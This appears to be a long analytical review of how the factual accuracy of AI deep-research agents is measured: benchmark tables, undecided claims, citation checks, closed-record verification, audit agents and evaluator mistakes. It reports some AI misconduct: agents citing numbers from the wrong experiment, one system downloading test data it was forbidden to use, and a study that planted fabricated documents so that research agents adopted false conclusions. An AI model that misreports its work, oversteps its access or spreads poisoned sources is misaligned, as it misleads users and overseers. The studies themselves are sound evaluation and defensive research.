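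| System | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Right, as share of all checked | Right, as share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 47.7 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 82.3% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 76.6% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek | 19.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 76.4% | 91.4% |
| OpenAI | 35.0 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 76.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3 | 27.1 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 72.4% | 89.0% |
| Doubao | 56.1 | 7.4 | 17.2 | 69.5% | 88.3% |
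| Grok 4 | 29.2 | 5.4 | 12.6 | 61.8% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.8 | 6.2 | 16.4 | 60.7% | 85.0% |
| Perplexity | 36.2 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 58.9% | 79.9% |

Every system had more undecided statements than wrong ones, with 1.8 times as many for Perplexity and 3.9 times as many for Gemini. Wang and colleagues infer that weakly grounded claims are a bigger risk than outright errors. That may be true, but "undecided" also covers true statements whose evidence the agent failed to find.

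### What to do with undecided statements

Perplexity's published score is 58.9%, or 36.16 correct statements out of 61.34 checked. Excluding the 16.10 undecided statements raises it to 79.9% (36.16/45.24). The same change raises Manus from 82.3% to 95.5%, so the gap between first and last place shrinks from 23 points to 16. OpenAI also overtakes DeepSeek, and Claude overtakes Grok, but neither swap means much. OpenAI and DeepSeek were only 0.2 points apart on the published score, and the margin of error on that difference is at least two points.

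The published score measures how much of a report the agent could confirm, which suits a reader who wants to rely only on confirmed statements. The other score measures how often the agent's definite verdicts were favourable. It equals the share of true statements in the report only if undecided statements are true as often as decided ones, which nobody has checked.

Because some statements were left undecided, each system's accuracy is better given as a range than as a single score. If all the definite verdicts are correct, between 58.9% and 85.2% of Perplexity's statements are true, compared with between 82.3% and 96.1% of Manus's. The ranges overlap slightly, so the two systems could be equally accurate, but only if nearly all of Perplexity's undecided statements were true and nearly all of Manus's were false.

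Accuracy also has little to do with how many statements a report makes. Gemini's reports contained 87 checkable statements on average and DeepSeek's 25, but almost the same share were right. A typical Gemini report had about twice as many wrong statements as a DeepSeek report and more than three times as many right ones. Wang and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between volume and accuracy, but the correlation across the nine systems is about −0.07, which is practically none. Good writing didn't go with accuracy either, as Manus and DeepSeek received the two lowest scores for report quality.

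### Newer versions in early 2026

*MiroEval* (2026), published in March by the team behind the MiroThinker research agents, used an evaluator of the same design, also running on GPT-5-mini. It covered 13 systems, seven of them from companies in the earlier comparison. On 70 text-only tasks, 83.3% of OpenAI's statements were right, up from 76.2% in the 2025 study. Claude's share rose from 60.7% to 69.8%, while Manus's fell from 82.3% to 72.6%, taking it from first place to sixth.

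These changes don't show that OpenAI's product improved or that Manus's got worse, because the tasks changed along with the products. The choice of tasks can change which product scores higher. Half of the 70 questions imitate real users' questions, and on those Claude beat Manus 70.1% to 67.9%. The other half were generated automatically from recent news, and on those Manus beat Claude 77.2% to 69.6%.

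Which system ranks first depends on how undecided statements are treated. OpenAI leads on the published score, with MiroThinker-H1 second at 81.1%. Leaving out the undecided statements and pooling the tasks puts MiroThinker-H1 ahead, by 95.9% to 95.1%. MiroThinker-H1 is the team's own product, so the team chose a formula that ranked it second when another would have ranked it first. *MiroEval* also describes a negative relationship between the number of claims and their accuracy, but the correlation in its figures is only about −0.2, too weak to mean much with 13 systems.

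### Accurate reports with almost no citations

In a February 2026 paper, Ben Avraham and colleagues used DREAM to evaluate three open-source systems on 231 questions from three benchmarks. SmolAgents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had the highest factuality score at 58.2, followed by Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research at 55.1 and LangChain's Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, at 44.6. But LangChain's system had the highest citation integrity score at 15.9, followed by SmolAgents at 4.8 and Tongyi at 1.0.

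LangChain cited a source for roughly three quarters of its claims, but the source supported only 10% to 20% of the cited claims. SmolAgents cited a source for about 5% to 15% of its claims. Tongyi gave no citations on two of the three benchmarks, including DeepResearch Bench, where it had the best factuality score. A citation check would therefore favour the system that the investigation found least accurate. Missing citations still matter, because readers have to find the evidence themselves to verify most claims in a SmolAgents report.

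Commercial models also cite unreliably. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) found that over 94% of the links from the strongest models worked, but the linked pages supported only 39% to 77% of the statements. The paper calls the second measure "factual accuracy", although it only checks statements against the pages they cite.

DREAM's scores aren't directly comparable with DeepResearchEval's. DREAM checks only the 30 most salient claims in each report and gives half a point for partial support, so a score of 58 doesn't mean that 42% of the claims were false. The three systems ran on different models, so the comparison doesn't show which has the best design.

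### Changing the evaluator's model

DREAM normally runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from the same developer as the model inside SmolAgents. To test how stable the scores are, Ben Avraham and colleagues repeated the evaluation with two other models on DeepResearch Bench. The factuality scores were:

| Evaluator's model | Tongyi | SmolAgents | LangChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6 | 57.6 | 46.0 |
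| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.5 | 54.5 | 47.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.6 | 58.8 | 49.0 |

All three models ranked the systems in the same order. SmolAgents came closest to first place when Claude was the evaluator, which might reflect a slight preference for a related model, but the difference is only about two points. The rankings for writing quality differed, with Claude placing Tongyi first by a quarter of a point and the other two models placing it last.

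The paper describes the changes in absolute scores as "minor fluctuations", which is true of factuality but not of every other measure. On DREAM's measure of the reputation of cited websites, SmolAgents scored 9 when Claude did the scoring and 61 when DeepSeek did. Anyone who quotes a single DREAM score should therefore name the model that produced it.

Other teams have mostly tested the stability of broader scores. When Wang and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 as the judge of report quality, seven of nine systems kept their places, although the top score fell from 8.5 to 5.3 out of 10. That check didn't include the fact-checking agent. For *MiroEval*, switching from a GPT judge to a Gemini one raised overall scores by 13 to 17 points without changing the order, but those scores combine factuality with writing and research process. The evidence that factuality rankings stay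 the same when the evaluator's model changes comes from DREAM's test of three systems. All three evaluator models in that test followed the same procedure, so they could share any mistakes it causes.

### The second half of 2026

In Yu and colleagues' error analysis of October 2026, GPT-5 read the full traces of two open-source frameworks on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench, without checking claims on the web. In 25 of Open Deep Research's runs and 80 of Step Deep Research's, it found claims that the collected evidence didn't support. It found no error of any kind in 44 and 13 runs respectively. The benchmark's own citation scores for the two frameworks were much closer, at 46.8% and 41.4%.

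Two features of this study could exaggerate the difference. GPT-5 was both the evaluator and the model inside Open Deep Research, the framework it rated better. GPT-5 also evaluated without searching, so it could count a true statement from a model's memory as a hallucination.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026) traces unsupported sentences in reports to the agent that introduced them. In Nvidia's AI-Q, where a main agent directs several others, the main agent caused 84.7% of the errors in the final reports, and most of those were citation errors. The paper measures support from the cited sources, so it doesn't show how many of the sentences were false.

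The best recent figures on factual accuracy come from finance. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for 230 real requests, from simple lookups to full investment research. It covers 18 combinations of a model and a harness, which is the program that runs the model and gives it tools. The models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3.

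An auditing agent first checks each claim against the tested system's trace, then consults outside sources if the evidence there is insufficient or contradictory. It calls a claim hallucinated only if the trace doesn't support it and the evidence refutes it. In one case, Kimi K3 wrote that a company's shares had risen 16.6% since the start of the year, although the prices it had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%.

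Hallucinated claims were rare, at 0.03% to 2.38% of all claims, but between 0.9% and 47.0% of responses contained at least one. Long responses make many claims, so even a low error rate per claim can affect a large share of responses. If 1% of claims are hallucinated and the errors are independent, a report with 50 claims has a roughly 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of containing at least one. On average, 12.2% of responses to the simplest requests contained a hallucinated claim, compared with 19.6% for the most complex.

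GPT-6 Astra had the lowest share of affected responses, even though 14.8% of its claims were true but had no support in its trace. Depending on the system, between 43% and 91% of unsupported claims were true. A judge that reads only traces, as GPT-5 did for Yu and colleagues, could not distinguish these true claims from fabricated ones.

Zhou and colleagues state that their hallucination rate is not a complete error rate. It leaves out undecided claims and false claims that a system copied faithfully from a bad source. The smallest rates are also uncertain. Financial experts disagreed with the auditor on about 8% of the sampled claims that lacked support in the trace. If claims without that support make up 15% of a system's output, the disagreements would affect 1.2% of all its claims, many times the lowest hallucination rate. Some of the disagreements were probably about whether a claim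 was true or undecided, which wouldn't change the rate. A difference between 1% and 40% of responses is still too large for these disagreements to explain.

None of these factuality scores falls when a report leaves something out. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured omissions in October by comparing reports from 16 agents with hidden lists of facts from Wikipedia. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 57.0% on a combined measure of breadth and depth, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.8%. Because the lists average about 300 items per question, a good report could reasonably omit many of them, so the scores are more useful for comparing agents than for judging how much any of them missed.

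### From a measured share to an error rate

An evaluator's count of bad statements combines the report's errors with the evaluator's own. If e is the true share of bad statements, c the share of those that the evaluator catches, and w the share of good statements that it wrongly flags, then:

flagged share = e × c + (1 − e) × w

e = (flagged share − w) / (c − w)

DeepResearchEval's agent didn't confirm 17.7% of Manus's statements and 41.1% of Perplexity's. The agent's c and w are unknown because its developers published only its overall rate of agreement with experts. The table shows what the true shares of bad statements would be under three assumptions about c and w. The first uses the rates estimated earlier for DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues found to be 83.4% accurate.

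| Bad statements caught | Good statements wrongly flagged | Manus | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 12% | 9% | 44% |
| 90% | 5% | 15% | 42% |
| 80% | 15% | 4% | 40% |

Perplexity's rate hardly changes, but Manus's varies almost fourfold. The evaluator's own errors therefore matter most for the best systems, because more of the flags on their reports are false alarms.

Manus stays ahead in every row because both systems get the same correction. But an evaluator may make more mistakes on one system's reports than on another's, for instance if those reports rely on specialised sources that are hard to find. OpenAI's share of right statements was about four points higher than Qwen's. If both had the same true error rate of about 15%, the agent could produce this gap by wrongly flagging four or five more of every 100 correct statements in Qwen's reports. A gap of 20 points would require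 a much larger bias.

Measuring c and w separately for each system would settle the matter, but it requires many expert labels. Wang and colleagues' experts labelled 80 statements, which would be about nine per system if spread evenly.

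## Checks against a closed record

When an evaluator searches the web and finds nothing, it can't tell whether the claim is false or the search was poor. This is less of a problem if the report describes something that left a complete record, such as an experiment's result files, a company's filings for one quarter, or the transcript of a medical consultation. The evaluator can go through all the evidence, so it can check even a claim that something is absent, and a second evaluator can repeat the check on the same material.

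A check against a closed record shows only whether the report matches the record, which may itself be wrong. A badly designed experiment can produce a traceable number, and a true claim based on outside knowledge will have no support in the record. Some of these checkers are static graders, like FActScore, but their fixed materials can contain thousands of entries, so finding the right one is still hard.

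### The right number from the wrong run

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied papers that nine AI agents had written about their own experiments. The papers came from the benchmark Into the Unknown, which gave each agent 15 open research problems and published the files from every run. The benchmark's judge, a language model, passed 21 of the 135 papers on research integrity. Commentators tend to describe such failures as fabrication, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers by hand to check whether the agents had made them up.

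Of these numbers, 211 were reported results rather than settings or extraction errors. The annotators traced 158 of them to the right result in the agent's files. Another 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and only six were missing. The agent may not have invented those six, since it can calculate a value without saving it.

One paper credited its proposed method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. Another gave a multiplier of 1.57, but the only matching value in its files was the number of seconds a step took. Long runs write thousands of values to their files, so a short number will often appear somewhere by coincidence. Checking only whether a number appeared in the files let through between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

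Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around each number. It uses no language model and works as follows:

1. It takes a number from the paper together with the surrounding text or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value.
3. It scores how well the labels on each entry match the words around the number.
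4. It repeats the search with ten slightly different values, called decoys. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
5. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

If C is the set of words around the number and E the set of words in the entry's labels, the score is:

score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Suppose C has nine words, E has four, and they share three. Together they contain ten distinct words, so the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. In one paper, the number 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored only 0.11. The checker didn't certify it, and the annotators agreed it wasn't the result described in the sentence.

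The word score filters out most real values attached to the wrong result, and the decoys protect against wrong values that happen to match an entry with suitable labels. When the researchers altered numbers on purpose, the word score alone certified 18.9% of the altered numbers, and adding the decoys cut this to 1.3%.

The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and the annotators judged 78 of those (92%) traceable. The annotators belonged to the research team but didn't see the checker's verdicts. In a sample weighted to represent whole papers, the checker certified about a quarter of all claims.

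The team also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the three best-matching entries for each number and had it make the same judgement. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, about twice as many as the checker, but also 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, compared with the checker's seven. Among the 129 numbers not used in tuning, 89% of the numbers accepted by each method were traceable. When both accepted a number, it was traceable in 51 of 52 cases.

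### What an unverified claim means

The checker left 126 of the labelled numbers uncertified. The annotators had traced 80 of these to the right source, so treating "not verified" as "false" would reject 80 good numbers to remove 46 bad ones. Many of the misses had mundane causes. For example, when a sentence reports several numbers, many of its words are unrelated to any given number, which lowers the score.

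This also complicates comparisons between agents. Across 99 papers, the checker certified 76% of the numbers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those from its GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% from each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the OpenAI agents' numbers are more traceable, because in the labelled sample the checker found about half of the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents combined. But they built the sample so that about 40% of its numbers were certified, which pushes the share found towards the same value for every agent. In whole papers, the checker found only about a third of traceable numbers on average, but it must have found most of Astra's, since it certified 76% of all Astra's numbers. Some of the gap in certification rates may therefore come from clearer labels in the OpenAI agents' files.

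In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 investment memos about 30 companies over 12 quarters. For each memo, the agent could use only a fixed bundle of official documents, such as the quarterly filing and the earnings release. An automatic verifier then checked 77,272 claims against the same bundles. It labeled a claim refuted only if evidence about the same company, period and measure contradicted it, and unverified if the claim was checkable but the bundle didn't settle it.

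| Agent | Claims per memo | Refuted | Unverified | Memos with a refuted claim | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63.2 | 1.77% | 5.19% | 36.9% | 68% |
| Claude | 49.8 | 1.28% | 10.57% | 40.6% | 47% |
| DeepSeek | 48.4 | 1.17% | 7.92% | 40.3% | 43% |
| Qwen | 53.3 | 1.19% | 6.71% | 41.1% | 47% |

If unverified claims counted as false, Codex would go from the highest error rate of the four to the lowest, and Claude's error rate would rise from 1.3% to nearly 12%. This choice also affects open-web scores, but here the bundle at least contains everything the agent was allowed to use.

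As in *AgenticFinBench*, a low error rate per claim still affected many texts, and about four in ten memos contained at least one refuted claim. The last column shows the share of memos expected to contain one if errors were independent, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the refuted share and n the number of claims per memo. Codex's actual share is far below the expected one because its errors cluster. Its affected memos contained three refuted claims on average, compared with about 1.5 for the other agents.

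About a third of Codex's refuted claims were statements that the company had not disclosed some figure when it had. A memo on Home Depot made this mistake about comparable sales growth in three sections, although the earnings release reported a 0.8% increase. An evaluator could hardly confirm on the open web that a figure is undisclosed, but it can search every document in a fixed bundle.

People reviewed 200 of the refuted claims and confirmed the verdict on 188. Luo and colleagues also describe a review of claims the verifier had accepted, but their paper has placeholders where the results should be. The number of wrong claims the verifier accepted is unknown, and the true error rate could be higher. Luo and colleagues also found memos that presented events from after the quarter as established facts. Nothing in the bundle contradicts such a claim, so the verifier may label it unverified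 even if it is false and the memo's whole outlook depends on it.

### Records that an auditor can use

A complete record is of limited use if the auditor can't find the relevant part. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves each step as a separate checkpoint containing the query, the resulting report and the code. Audit agents can search these checkpoints, answer a scientist's questions about them and rerun analyses.

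To test the audit agents, the team took 50 claims from the system's final report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. Each audit agent had to identify the altered claims. The team repeated the test with five different selections of claims, and also ran it on reports from two other systems, Kosmos and a general coding agent.

An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol reached an average F1 of 0.965 when it had DiscoveryAgent's trace, about the score for finding 24 of the 25 altered claims with one false alarm. With only the report, it averaged 0.268, about the score for flagging nine of the 50 claims at random. Flagging all 50 would score 0.667. The auditor was therefore almost useless without the trace, which makes sense because an inflated percentage can look as plausible as the original.

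Auditors did less well with the other systems' traces, especially auditors running on smaller models. One altered claim from Kosmos gave the share of stars with data in a certain colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors caught the change, because the summary they found didn't contain the number and only pointed to another file.

These auditors compared altered claims with an intact trace, whereas the judges in REFLECT scored damaged traces. The test favours the auditors because the record contains a correct version of every altered claim. It also can't reveal mistakes in the research itself, because an unaltered claim counts as correct if it matches the trace.

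The team then tested whether audit agents help people. They planted errors in a research paper based on one of DiscoveryAgent's runs and gave eight reviewers an hour each to find them. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the trace and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code | With trace and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
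| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but four people per group are too few to measure it precisely. The second group had both the agent and access to the trace, so the trial doesn't show how much the agent helped beyond the trace alone. As in other planted-error tests, the 19 reported problems that matched no planted error aren't necessarily false alarms.

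Queen and colleagues also describe natural errors that audits exposed. In a genetics project, the system had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes starting with "CD" as related. This undermined the conclusion of that round of research. The mistake was in the record, but the auditor needed some knowledge of biology to recognise it.

### Finding where a mistake began

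A trace can also show which step introduced an error. In one of DiscoveryAgent's projects, an audit agent found that the system had downloaded test data it was forbidden to use, and identified the round when this happened. The team tightened the controls and resumed from the checkpoint before that round, so the earlier work wasn't lost.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* has a systematic method for citation mistakes in systems where several agents pass information along. It starts from a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support, and compares it with everything the agent that wrote it had received. The method looks for four errors in this order:

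1. Hallucination: the agent's inputs don't support the sentence.
2. Uncited input reliance: the inputs support it, but only with the help of material that had no citation.
3. Uncited output: the agent had cited material but left out the citation.
4. Insufficient citations: the agent gave some of the necessary citations but not all.

If the agent made none of these errors, the method repeats the test on the agent that produced the supporting passage. It stops when it finds an error or reaches a source document. Each test involves only one agent's inputs, so the evaluator doesn't have to compare the sentence with hundreds of full documents.

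The method traced most of the errors in the final reports of Nvidia's AI-Q to the main agent. Yet that agent made mistakes in only 30.9% of its sampled sentences, compared with 70.8% for the research agents. One reason is that many of the research agents' mistakes never reach the final report. Another is probably that the method starts with the main agent and stops at the first error. If a research agent invents a fact and the main agent then drops the citation for it, the method attributes the error only to the main agent.

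The method's verdicts matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences. Tracing an error that began several agents back requires several correct verdicts in a row, so those attributions are probably less reliable.

The diagnosis led to two repairs to AI-Q. One replaced the research agents' notes with the original snippets from the cited pages. The other added an instruction telling the main agent not to use information without a citation. Each raised the share of sentences with adequate citations from 64.5% to just under 70%, although standard errors of three to four percentage points make the exact gain uncertain. Report quality stayed about the same.

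### Omissions and matters of judgement

Even a complete record doesn't determine what a text should contain. The best evidence on this comes from AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from medical consultations. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none involving a real patient, through three commercial products and checked the resulting 565 notes against the transcripts.

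A language model proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two models then examined each of these candidates, with instructions to reject it if there was any defensible reason to do so, and a third model settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618 candidates, or 10.5%, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one upheld error. The share upheld varied widely by type of error:

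| Type of error | Candidates | Upheld | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measured value | 115 | 37 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 97 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 28 | 20.7% |
| Wrong or invented timing | 366 | 39 | 10.7% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 78 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 46 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 25 | 4.5% |

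A wrong dose is easy to establish by comparing the note with the record of the consultation. In one consultation, the clinician said the patient could take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose, 500 mg up to four times a day. In another, the clinician told the patient to stay off work, and the note left this out. The record shows that the advice was omitted, but not whether the note should have included it.

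The panel's reasons for rejecting omissions fit this explanation. Fox and colleagues had a model re-examine 40 rejected omissions. It found that the missing fact wasn't important enough in 17 cases, wasn't needed in that kind of note in nine, appeared elsewhere in the note in ten, and was never in the transcript in one. It considered only the other three rejections mistaken. The panel also upheld 15.3% of the omissions it rated highly important, almost the same as the 15.7% for highly important candidates of all types.

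The 6.1% depends heavily on the panel's instructions. It is not the rate at which scribes omit things, and it doesn't mean that the other 94% of candidates were false. Fox and colleagues had one of the panel's models review 1,295 of the candidates again, keeping anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share that this model upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The change was greatest for text under the wrong heading, where the panel had upheld 4.3% and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%, and it was much smaller for wrong doses. The relative gap between types of error also shrank, from a range of 3% to 31% under the panel to a range of 63% to 94% under the lenient instructions.

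Clinicians' reviews didn't settle which standard is better. Two clinicians, one of them an author of the study, reviewed separate samples and together confirmed 32 of 33 upheld errors. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be errors. The panel may have been too strict, or the clinicians may have tended to accept whatever someone had flagged. The study's authors work for a company that sells evaluation tools, but they didn't use its products for these results.

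Omissions are also harder to detect. In the audits of the coding agent's report on variable stars, all three auditors missed that someone had removed a warning about using the same data to choose and evaluate a model. Fox and colleagues report similar results from a companion study of notes with known errors. Language-model judges distinguished notes with added or altered content from clean ones fairly well, scoring 0.79 to 0.94 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. For notes with missing content, they scored only 0.50 to 0.63.

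Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped somewhat. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of the clean ones, while another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both missed omissions when the same information appeared elsewhere in the note.

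## Wrong verdicts examined one by one

Average scores show how often an evaluator makes mistakes, but individual cases are better for understanding why. Wang and colleagues published five disputes between DeepResearchEval's agent and a human expert, along with a few sample verdicts. Huang and colleagues published one success and two failures of DeepFact-Eval, and some of its disagreements with older test sets.

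A single case can show that a kind of mistake happens, but not how often, because the developers choose which cases to publish. In both of DeepFact-Eval's published failures, it accepted a bad claim, although its overall results imply that it also rejects about one in eight good claims. Huang and colleagues list incomplete retrieval as another weakness of DeepFact-Eval, but give no example. Some of the published rulings are debatable.

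### Nothing found, but labelled wrong

One of Wang and colleagues' sample verdicts concerns a statement that only 27% of Americans believe AI has a positive effect on science and medicine. The agent found two documents from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. They reported that 44% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on health care and 17% expected a positive effect on the United States as a whole. Since neither number was 27%, the agent returned "wrong".

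But the statement refers to "surveys" without naming Pew, and the quoted passages don't concern a question about science and medicine. Another pollster may have asked that question. Unless the surrounding text attributed the figure to Pew, "unknown" would have been the better label. Wang and colleagues present the verdict as normal output, not as a mistake.

The agent may have searched too narrowly, but it made a more serious mistake in the last step, when it treated a missing number as a contradiction. It should return "wrong" only if it can quote a passage that can't be true if the claim is. A second model could enforce this rule using the source excerpts already in the agent's records.

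The agent handled a similar gap better in one of the disputes. A report stated that Dutch and EU-wide measures had tightened export controls on chipmaking equipment, including pellicles, the thin films that protect the patterned masks used to print chips. The agent found a Dutch measure from September 2024 but no EU-wide rule on pellicles, so it returned "unknown", which left open the possibility that an EU rule existed. The human expert had accepted the whole sentence, but the referee, an expert assisted by GPT-5.2, sided with the agent.

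### The right subject but the wrong point

DeepFact-Eval's two published failures are harder to spot because the agent found relevant papers and described them correctly. In the first, a report stated that some research proposes training special reward models to evaluate long texts. A reward model is trained to score outputs the way people would. The agent opened the cited paper, which credited an earlier study with proposing such a model, and returned "supported". The human expert checked the earlier study and found that it had used existing language models as judges and hadn't trained a reward model.

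The agent retrieved a description of the document that contained the decisive detail, but not the document itself. Its follow-up questions recover details from the documents it has retrieved, so they missed this one. When a verdict depends on one paper's description of another, the evaluator should retrieve the paper described.

The expert's label, "contradictory", seems too strong. The claim is only that some research proposes such models, and one misdescribed study doesn't rule out others. "Inconclusive" would fit Huang and colleagues' definitions better, although the choice doesn't affect the two-label scores.

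In the second failure, a report stated that the research agent DeepResearcher was tested on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and described these question sets as "multi-hop", meaning that their questions require combining several facts. The evaluator agent confirmed that DeepResearcher's developers had used all three sets and that a model had judged the answers. It didn't check the word "multi-hop", which is wrong for Natural Questions because its questions usually need only one fact.

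The search worked, but the agent gave a verdict on the whole sentence after checking only part of it. Listing the parts of a sentence and requiring evidence for each would help if the list were detailed enough. An item as broad as "DeepResearcher uses multi-hop question sets" would still pass, since two of the three sets qualify. The evaluator would have to check the description against each set separately.

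### One sentence, two readings

Some disputes are about what the claim means. One claim in SciFact, the older test set of scientific claims, is that bone marrow cells contribute to adult macrophage (immune cell) compartments. SciFact labels it false, based on an abstract describing a transplant experiment in which the donor's marrow seemed to contribute little. The agent, DeepFact-Eval, read it as a general claim and accepted it because marrow-derived cells do supply macrophages in some tissues, and the reviewers agreed with the agent.

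DeepFact-Eval's verdict was right for the sentence as written, but not for the meaning SciFact's creators seem to have intended. DeepFact-Eval normally reads the full report to avoid this problem, but SciFact doesn't supply one. The failure happened before the investigation began, when someone separated the claim from the experiment it described. Storing the relevant conditions with the claim, such as the tissue and the type of experiment, would fix this.

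Context doesn't settle every dispute, as one of Wang and colleagues' examples shows. The claim was that AI-based virtual triage, which sorts patients by urgency, is effective at identifying people with potentially life-threatening conditions who hadn't intended to seek care. The agent found some examples of tools that flagged urgent cases, but also evidence that their performance varies widely, so it returned "unknown". The referee called this too strict, because the examples were enough to support the claim.

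The referee has a point if "is effective" means that some tools have done this, but the agent was right to hesitate if it means that such tools generally do it. The published excerpts also don't mention people who hadn't planned to seek care, so "unknown" looks defensible on either reading. The agent should record how it interprets an ambiguous claim before it searches, and include that interpretation in the verdict so that readers can see that a dispute like this one is about wording.

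### Sources that disagree or go out of date

A report described a coaching certificate from the basketball federation FIBA Europe as a two-year programme for coaches of players aged 15 to 20. The agent found a magazine article that gave the length as three years, but found no source for the age range. It returned "unknown". The human expert had accepted the claim, but the referee again sided with the agent.

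The agent avoided the expert's mistake, but its verdict gives the reader little information. The programme's length may have changed between intakes, so both figures could be right. The agent would have been more useful if it had looked for the organiser's course description for the relevant year and reported separately on whether the programme exists, its length and the age range.

Newer research can also change the answer. One claim that SciFact marks as true is that medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) doesn't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The evidence is a 2011 study in which current users had 0.83 times the risk of non-users. DeepFact-Eval rejected the claim because of later studies. Huang and colleagues point to one from 2024 that had a longer follow-up and found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

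The agent was right to look beyond the older study, but it seems to have overstated what the newer ones show. The newer studies cover broader outcomes, including high blood pressure, while the claim is only about serious events. High blood pressure could become more common among users without a measurable rise in serious events. A verdict of "inconclusive" would have been safer than a rejection. An evaluator should check that newer evidence measures the same outcome in a similar group of people before using it to overturn a claim.

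### Errors that the evaluator shares with the writer

In all of these cases, the evaluator could have reached a better verdict by reading more or reasoning more carefully, but that may not be enough when an evaluator relies on the same faulty material as the writer.

In the extreme case, an evaluator uses the report itself as evidence. This may have happened in Wang and colleagues' dispute over the price of basic AI triage systems. The agent listed four pieces of evidence for the claimed range of $50,000 to $200,000. Three came from companies and gave different ranges, such as $50,000 to $300,000 for small clinics. The fourth matched the claim exactly. It is easy to mistake for another web page, but it is labeled "Provided Part", and the agent's instructions use "part" to mean the segment of the report it has to check.

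If so, the agent was right to return "unknown", but the referee overruled it because the "original source" gave the range. The published case has no record of the referee opening a page cited in that segment. If it didn't open one, it used the claim as evidence for itself. A program could prevent this by rejecting any evidence that has no outside address or that repeats the report's wording.

Shared errors are usually less obvious. If the writer and the evaluator use the same search engine, both may find the Norvale council's outdated page and conclude that the council has 31 seats. If they run on related models, both may have learned the same error in training. Suppose a report contains 20 false claims and the evaluator normally catches 80%, or 16. If eight of the 20 come from misleading pages that the evaluator also finds, and it catches only a quarter of those, the total falls to about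 12.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (July 2026) show in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* that a bad source can easily mislead a research agent. They chose a false conclusion for each of the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, for example that a chemistry program has a feature that doesn't exist. They then generated documents that supported it and added them to the sources the agents could retrieve, without publishing them on the web. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if the report endorsed it.

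The main experiments covered six combinations of an open-source research framework and a language model. Without the fabricated documents, none of the reports adopted the false conclusions. With one document available, an average of 54.7% did, and the average never exceeded 61.0% with up to five documents. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which received the documents as files, adopted 27% of the false conclusions with one document and 54% with three. An agent is unlikely to invent the same nonexistent feature by chance, so the 0% result without documents is unsurprising, but it confirms that the documents caused the errors.

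This experiment tested report writers, so any conclusion about evaluators is an inference. An evaluator may be more sceptical than a writer because it is testing a specific claim rather than looking for material to use. But an evaluator that finds a fabricated document may take it as independent confirmation of the report.

Zhu and colleagues also tested something close to an evaluator, an agent they added to DeerFlow, one of the frameworks. It searched for evidence on each important claim in a finished report, then corrected, qualified or removed the claims that failed. The agent ran on the same model as the writer and searched the same sources, including the fabricated ones. The share of reports with the false conclusion fell from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 20–58%. With the model Intern-S1-Pro, it fell only from 76% to 58%, so about three quarters of the errors remained.

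This is the most direct evidence that a checker can miss errors it shares with the writer. But it doesn't show how much the shared model contributed and how much the shared sources did. Testing one checker with a different model and another with clean sources would separate the two causes.

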